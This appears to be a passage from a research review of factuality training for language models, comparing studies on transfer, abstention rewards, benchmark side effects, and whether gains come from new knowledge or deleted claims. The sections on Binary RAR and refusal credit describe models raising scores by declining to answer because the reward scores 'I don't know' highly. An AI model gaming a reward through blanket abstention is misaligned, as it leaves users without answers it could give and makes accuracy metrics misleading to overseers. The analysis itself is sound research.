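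*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), from the University of Washington and Stanford, tested whether factuality training on one subject area carries over to others, using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Before finetuning, the model writes ten answers about each subject. A probe removes the claims in which the model seems to have low confidence, and another model merges the rest into a new text to train on. The team trained separate models on biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms, then tested each on all three.

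The table shows the percentage of claims that the matching Wikipedia text supports. The "random" column is a control in which the team trained on the tested subject but kept claims at random, which shortens the answers without making the training text more accurate.

| Test | Model | Untrained | Same subject, random claims | Biographies, filtered | Same subject, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
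| Plots | Mistral-7B | 13.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| Plots | Llama-2-7B | 47.4 | 50.5 | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms | Mistral-7B | 34.6 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms | Llama-2-7B | 33.2 | 41.2 | 49.2 | 65.1 |

Training on biographies gave between half and four fifths of the gain from training on the tested subject. Some of this gain comes from shorter answers. Mistral's medical answers shrank from 66 claims to 24, and Llama's from 68 to 28. On plots, the biography-trained Llama beat the random control by less than three points, so brevity may explain most of its improvement. The medical result is stronger evidence of transfer, because the biography-trained Llama was eight points more accurate than the control even though its answers had about twice as many claims as the control's.

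Refusals carried over less well from biographies to other subjects. After training on biographies, Mistral declined 29% of the biography requests but only 2.5% of the plots and none of the medical terms. After training directly on those subjects, it declined 32% of the plots and 18% of the medical terms. The model seems to have learned from biographies to leave out doubtful claims in general, but to decline only when asked about people. Both models trained on plots, however, declined about 45% of the biographies.

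All three subjects are also fairly similar, since every prompt names one thing that has its own Wikipedia article. None of these studies trained a model with online reinforcement learning on biographies alone and then tested it on open questions, such as how saltwater barriers protect aquifers, so it is unclear whether such training would help there.

### Why biographies may be a special case

Every prompt in the Biography benchmark is "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. A model can improve its score a good deal just by judging whether it recognizes the name, because that judgment affects every claim in the answer. A question about how OLED and QLED displays differ has no such cue, because the model probably knows something about both, and any doubtful claims are scattered among safe ones.

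Biographies also suit the verifier, because Wikipedia covers people well. Tian and colleagues had people check some of Llama-1's answers, and the human ratings suggest that this advantage matters. Training raised accuracy on biographies by 26 points according to the human raters and 25 according to FActScore. On medical questions, it raised accuracy by 18 points according to the raters and 27 according to FActScore. If that pattern holds generally, an automatic score that is reliable for biographies could overstate progress on other topics.

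Relevance was also easier to judge, at least in 2023. Tian and colleagues found that essentially all the facts in their biographies were about the right person, so they stopped checking for relevance. Online training can make that assumption false, as it did with the filler answers about Leon Wildes and Diego Suarez.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Short questions are a harder test of transfer because other correct claims can't offset a wrong answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested their models on PopQA, which asks for single facts, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They prompted the models to answer "I don't know" when unsure. The table gives the percentage of questions answered wrongly.

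| Test | Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 82.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 51.3 | 37.3 |

Binary RAR's improvement comes from declining to answer questions, not from answering more of them correctly. After training, the 8B model declined 55% of PopQA questions and 28% of GPQA questions. The published rates imply that correct answers on PopQA fell from about 20% to 18% of all questions, while wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points, or about 18 fewer wrong answers for each correct one lost. On GPQA the ratio was roughly five to one, which is less impressive but still favorable.

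The model therefore chose well which questions to skip. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it had previously been right on only about 5% of the PopQA questions it now declined, compared with 22% of all the questions it had attempted. It could also still answer as well as before when told to guess.

The model learned to answer "I don't know" because of how the reward scores that answer. A typical reward for short questions gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no lower than declining to answer. Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" contradicts no document and earns 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues add that Qwen3 could express uncertainty before this training, so the reward only had to make it do so more often.

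In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave refusals much less credit than KnowRL did. This earlier work by the Peking University and Xiaomi group mixed long questions with short ones from TriviaQA and with mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution. For short questions, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing if the model has more than a 10% chance of being right, whereas KnowRL's main reward required 67%. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers for two models, one of them Xiaomi's MiMo-7B.

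| Model | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 36.5 → 45.9 | 61.5 → 27.9 | 1.9 → 2.2 | 51.1 → 14.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.7 → 45.4 | 65.9 → 28.9 | 2.7 → 1.8 | 70.6 → 13.0 |

Both models became more accurate on TriviaQA, which they had trained on. On SimpleQA, which was not in their training, they became more cautious but not more accurate. This is close to what the reward favors, because a model that is right on about 2% of SimpleQA questions should decline nearly all of them. The caution also came first on TriviaQA, where MiMo's wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps and its correct answers rose only after that.

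The trained Qwen model also refused about 30% of biography requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training on short questions, but training on long ones could also have taught the model to refuse. Their long-form reward is 1 if every claim is supported, minus up to 0.2 for giving too little information and another 0.2 for formatting faults. If a refusal counts as fully supported in training, as it does in their evaluation, a refusal with no formatting faults earns at least 0.8, while a biography with one false claim earns 0.

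Refusals also inflate the score for error-free biographies, which rose from 5% to 44%. If refusals don't count as error-free, the model wrote an error-free biography for about 14% of all prompts, or one in five of the biographies it wrote, which is still an improvement.

### When short answers get worse

Amatya and colleagues reproduced Meta's method and found that it had the opposite effect on short questions. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training, after the supervised stage alone, and after the supervised stage plus 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right, declined or got wrong.

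| Training | SimpleQA: correct | Declined | Wrong | TruthfulQA: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 10.8 | 47.6 |
| Supervised stage | 5.4 | 41.6 | 53.0 | 23.6 | 36.5 | 39.9 |
| Supervised stage and reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 36.8 | 40.1 |

Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 18.5 points. The model had already lost 18 of those points after the supervised stage, so reinforcement learning did not cause the drop. Reinforcement learning corrected 38 of the 817 answers and made 42 correct answers wrong, a difference well within chance. The drop was similar with another judge model, gpt-oss-120b, which graded more leniently.

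Accuracy on SimpleQA rose slightly, which makes it easy to miss that wrong answers more than tripled after the supervised stage, from 15% to 53%. The untrained model declined four out of five questions, while the model trained in this stage attempted most of them. By the usual definition for short questions, training meant to reduce hallucination made it much more frequent. On TruthfulQA, however, the model declined more often, so it had not become more willing to answer in general.

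Amatya and colleagues attribute the loss on short questions to a change in output format. The model used the required format of thinking followed by an answer in only 6% of its SimpleQA responses and under 1% of its TruthfulQA responses, and its SimpleQA answers were almost five times as long as the untrained model's. Meta's supervised examples all train the model to write long answers, which may have made it less likely to decline questions it can't answer. Chen and colleagues tested their own model only on the six long-form benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the fully trained version has the same problem. Repeating the short questions with the training prompt would show how much of the loss comes from the format mismatch.

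Binary RAR skipped the supervised stage and started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3, which could already answer briefly and decline to answer. The KL penalty kept the model close to that starting point. This difference in training could matter as much as the choice of reward.

### Reasoning, coding and following instructions

Chen, Asai and colleagues also ran ten benchmarks of general ability. Three test reasoning (BBH, GSM8K and Minerva, the last two on mathematics), and two test coding (HumanEval and MBPP). IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about length or format. The other four cover chat quality and knowledge. The rows for reasoning and coding are simple averages of the published scores.

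| Ability | 8B, before | 8B, VeriScore reward | 8B, Binary RAR | 4B, before | 4B, VeriScore reward | 4B, Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 78.6 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Coding | 75.5 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| All ten benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

Neither reward had much effect on reasoning or coding. The 8B model's two-point gain in reasoning under Binary RAR comes mostly from BBH, where its score rose by 4.0 points. The 4B model lost 2.4 points on the same test, so the gain is more likely noise than a benefit of factuality training. Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest that these abilities stayed intact because the training questions have little in common with mathematics or code.

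The VeriScore reward led to a lower overall average, 59.6, but about four fifths of the 8B model's loss comes from the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and its IFEval score rose. Binary RAR lowered IFEval by 1.4 to 2 points on both models, a small loss that is not visible in the average. The reward for overall quality, which did not target factuality, lowered the 4B model's IFEval score much more, from 86.1 to 74.3.

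Because the group also used these ten benchmarks to decide when to stop training, they are not a fully independent check.

Wang and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and relied on mathematics problems in the training mix. Their results on AIME, a mathematics competition, depended on the model. MiMo's score rose from 49.2% to 65.0% on the 2024 problems and from 39.2% to 52.5% on the 2025 problems. Qwen3-4B stayed at 62.5% on the 2024 problems and fell from 50.0% to 47.5% on the 2025 problems. In a version that did not check the model's reasoning for factual errors, Qwen lost about seven points on both. Wang and colleagues suspect that the new training partly overwrote the old because their mathematics data were worse than Qwen's original training data. MiMo's gains probably come from practice on the mathematics problems in the training mix, and they don't show whether a factuality reward helps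 with mathematics.

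## Whether training adds knowledge or changes what the model says

A model may make fewer false claims after training because it has learned new facts, because it now states facts from pretraining that it used to leave out, or because it has stopped stating things it was unsure of. Any of these can raise precision, but if the model has only become more selective, readers get fewer errors and no additional facts.

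### Why a reward rarely teaches a missing fact

Suppose a model does not know when a certain architect was born. A supervised training text that includes the date shows the model which words to produce. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a date itself, and it gets one score for the whole answer. A wrong date lowers the score slightly, but the score doesn't identify the date as the error or supply the right one. If the model guessed at random among the roughly 36,500 days in a century, about one in 9,000 groups of four answers would include the right date. Even then, in an answer with 40 claims, the right date would add only about 0.02 to Meta's precision term, and one mistaken verdict on any other claim would change the term by the same amount.

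*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) expresses this limit in bits. The policy writes the training answers itself, so all the useful information is in the rewards. With k answers per prompt, that is at most k bits if each reward is 1 or 0. Binary RAR uses eight answers per prompt, so it provides at most eight bits per prompt, while picking one date out of a century takes about 15. Meta's graded score can carry more than one bit, but it combines the verdicts on dozens of claims. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, supervised learning provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while methods such as GRPO provide a fixed amount per answer, regardless of its length.

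Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with GRPO, adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). That is enough space for fewer than 14 birth dates. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised training that adjusted the same number of values reached 83%. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior a great deal while adding almost no information, though it didn't test factual questions.

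In the long-form studies, the test questions also differ from the training questions. A lucky guess about one architect's birthday during training would not help the policy answer questions about another architect.

Supervised training can supply missing facts, but fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may also increase hallucinations. Chen and colleagues at Meta cite several earlier studies for this warning, including *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman and colleagues (2024). Lin and colleagues saw this problem in FLAME, where accuracy fell after they trained a model on answers written with retrieved documents. A likely reason is that the model also learns more generally to state things it has no basis for. Later methods therefore train on the model's own answers, which mostly contain what it could already say.

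### How much of the gain is deletion

Published claim counts give a rough estimate of how much of a gain comes from making fewer unsupported claims. Before training, Meta's Llama made 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims per answer, so 51.5% of its claims were supported. After training, it made 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported claims, which raised the share to 72.9%. If it had only cut its unsupported claims to 10.8, the share would have been 23.5/34.3, or 68.5%. The cut therefore accounts for about 17 of the 21 percentage points gained, or about 16 if the added supported claims are counted first.

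These are pooled shares, so they differ from the paper's average precision per answer (45.0% and 68.1%). The table shows the same calculation for Binary RAR's biographies and for Baidu's KLCF on the instruction-tuned 14B Qwen model. The KLCF counts are estimated from recall and precision on LongFact.

| Study | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Share if only unsupported claims had changed |
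|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, six benchmarks | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 | 51.5% → 72.9% | 68.5% |
| Binary RAR, 8B, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 | 29.3% → 63.2% | 63.8% |
| KLCF, LongFact | 26 → 44 | 7 → 10 | 78.8% → 80.8% | 72% |

Binary RAR raised precision entirely by removing incorrect claims. The model also lost a few correct claims, which slightly reduced the gain. With KLCF, unsupported claims increased, and precision rose only because supported claims increased faster.

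Meta's result depends on which model is used as the baseline. Reinforcement learning began from the supervised model, which made only 17.5 supported claims per answer. Chen and colleagues don't report that model's unsupported claims, but dividing supported claims by precision on each benchmark gives an estimate of 12.7 per answer. The same method gives 12.6 after reinforcement learning, somewhat higher than the reported 10.8. By this estimate, the supervised stage accounted for nearly all of the drop in unsupported claims, and it also removed six supported claims per answer. Reinforcement learning then added 11.5 supported claims with hardly any change in the number of unsupported ones. About half of those 11.5 only brought the model back to its original number of supported claims.

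Average counts also don't show when a model replaces one claim with another. When Meta's model changed the founding year of Bellevue Hospital from 1738 to 1736, the change counted as one unsupported claim removed and one supported claim added, although the model probably retrieved a fact it already held.

### Accuracy when the model has to answer

A more direct test is to forbid the model from declining to answer. If training added knowledge, accuracy should rise even when the model must guess. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran this test on PopQA's short questions and GPQA's science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

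| Test | Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 16.4 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B | 48.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-4B | 44.2 | 40.8 | 42.6 |

The 8B model gained 0.4 and 0.6 points under Binary RAR, which is too little to count as new knowledge, and it didn't measurably forget anything. Yet when it could decline to answer, its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so accuracy on attempted questions can nearly double without the model gaining knowledge.

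This is strong evidence about Binary RAR but weaker evidence about other rewards. Binary RAR scores "I don't know" as highly as a correct answer, so it doesn't reward the policy for recalling more. The VeriScore reward does give credit for supported claims, and accuracy fell slightly in all four comparisons after training with it, but that run was shorter and left out Meta's other reward terms. The models whose supported claims increased are Meta's and Baidu's, and their papers report no test of this kind.

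### Where the extra supported claims came from

Some of Meta's increase may not consist of useful facts. About two fifths of it comes from Factory, where the new claims are probably general statements. Correcting for VeriScore's errors could also shrink the increase from 5.5 claims per answer to about one.

Length is another explanation, particularly for Baidu. An answer with eight headings can include facts that a short answer has no room for, even if training added no knowledge. In a fair comparison, the untrained model would be prompted for an answer of the same length, but the untrained Qwen model wrote at its usual length.

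Still, some of the extra claims from Baidu's model are almost certainly facts the base model had already stored. During training, Li and colleagues' model came to cover about three quarters of KLCF's checklist, which lists only facts from the base model's sample answers. One long answer now contained much of what eight shorter ones had contained together. The three corrections in the answer about Amal Clooney also fit this explanation, because the trained model is unlikely to have guessed them all.

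Another complication in Meta's comparison is that the trained model reasons before it answers and the starting model does not. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning by itself helps models recall facts. It tested models with reasoning switched on and off, so their stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length still raised accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because writing down related facts made the answer easier to retrieve. However, invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

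Meta's model lists related facts in this way before it answers. But the format alone cannot explain the rise in supported claims, because the number of supported claims fell when supervised training introduced the format. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to use it better.

### Experiments on recalling stored facts

Whether reinforcement learning can improve recall depends first on how many facts a model has stored but fails to state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the article. They counted it as "known" only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played its first gig but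 fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Large models therefore store many facts that better training might help them recall. Smaller models had encoded fewer facts, so the 4- to 14-billion-parameter models in most factuality studies are probably missing more of them entirely.

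In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether reinforcement learning improves recall. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The models had to answer without reasoning, and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training set. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent.

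| Test | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved three of the four scores substantially. The training questions could not have supplied the tested facts, so the model must have become better at retrieving what it had stored, or at guessing. Yang and colleagues took each Natural Questions item that the models got wrong before reinforcement learning, and sampled those earlier models 128 times on it. The trained model gave the right answer as its main answer about 52% of the time if that answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84% of the time if it had appeared in at least 65.

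Yang and colleagues then compared the models when each had several attempts. With one or two attempts, a trained model did about as well as the untrained one with 16 or 32. When both had 256 attempts, they did almost equally well. The untrained model could therefore already produce most of the facts, and training made it much more likely to produce them on the first attempt.

The PopQA result seems to conflict with Binary RAR's, where forced accuracy did not change. Different rewards could explain this. Yang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, so the model got no reward for declining to answer and was always rewarded for recalling a fact correctly. They also trained on short questions like those in the test, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on chatbot conversations.

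Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar but smaller effect in a model that does reason, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B. Training on TriviaQA raised its accuracy by 9.9 points on that test and 4.2 on Natural Questions, but only 0.6 on SimpleQA. The TriviaQA gain was 27.1 points when answers had to match the reference text exactly, so much of that larger figure comes from learning to phrase answers as the test expects. The model's reasoning did not look clearly better after training. In many of the cases it newly got right, it simply stated the correct answer sooner.

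Neither study found a clear gain on SimpleQA, where the models were right less than 6% of the time before training. A reward can make a correct answer more common only if the policy sometimes writes one. Repeated attempts at the same question help. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the most useful training questions were those whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 samples, because further attempts eventually produced a few right answers and the reward made them more frequent. Meta's policy made a single pass through its questions and wrote only four answers to each, so it had far fewer chances to produce a rare fact.

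*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to rule out new knowledge as the source of any gains. Qwen3 models were trained with reinforcement learning on PopQA questions about facts that did not appear in a large collection of web text. They were then tested on facts that appeared there often but that the models had gotten wrong before training. The training and test questions covered different kinds of relations. Accuracy on the test questions rose from zero to 10.1% for the 8B model and 7.05% for the 30B model. Supervised training on the same questions reached less than 1% for both models.

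A model might get a few of these questions right on a second try even without training, because the researchers selected questions it had failed before. The supervised result suggests that this effect is small. But the text collection is only a stand-in for Qwen's training data, so some of the "unseen" facts may have been in that data.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the model generated new training answers. With GRPO, the 8B model reached 3.37% when the answers were collected once, 7.69% when they were refreshed once per pass through the data, and 10.1% when they were refreshed before every update. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own latest correct answers worked almost as well, at 9.62%. Fresh answers therefore mattered more than GRPO's penalty for bad ones. This may be one reason online training raised recall much more than DPO did in Baidu's experiments.

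These short-question experiments make it plausible that long-form training gets a model to state facts it already stores, but the rewards differ. On a short question, the policy is rewarded only for the one right answer, whereas a precision reward lets a long-form policy avoid a difficult fact and write an easier one. Baidu's checklist is closer to the short-question setup because it gives credit for particular facts.

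### An experiment that could settle the question

The sampling test that Yang and colleagues used on short questions could also work for long answers. Researchers would collect the supported claims that appear in a trained model's answers but not in its starting model's, leaving out filler. They would then have the starting model answer the same questions several hundred times, in the same reasoning format and at the same length, and count how often each claim appears. They could also ask it about each claim directly, since a long answer may leave out a fact that the model could state if asked.

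If most of the new claims appeared regularly in the starting model's samples, training would have changed what the model includes in its answers. If they appeared in one sample out of a hundred, training would have made stored facts much easier to retrieve. Claims that never appeared might be new knowledge, but the sampling could also have missed them. A fact with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer is missing from all 128 samples 28% of the time, and from all 256 samples 8% of the time.

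Models may also know some facts that they would not state in any practical number of samples. In Yang and colleagues' study, the trained models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions whose answers had never appeared in 128 samples, although training had not covered those facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared what models generate with what a scoring method can read from their internal activations. The scoring method revealed 40% more knowledge on average, and in extreme cases a model practically never generated an answer that the method ranked correctly every time.

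Events that happened after a model's pretraining data ended would provide a cleaner test of new knowledge, because the model cannot have learned about them in pretraining. If reinforcement learning with a web-search verifier made the model state facts about these events correctly more often than guessing would allow, the knowledge would have to come from the reinforcement learning.
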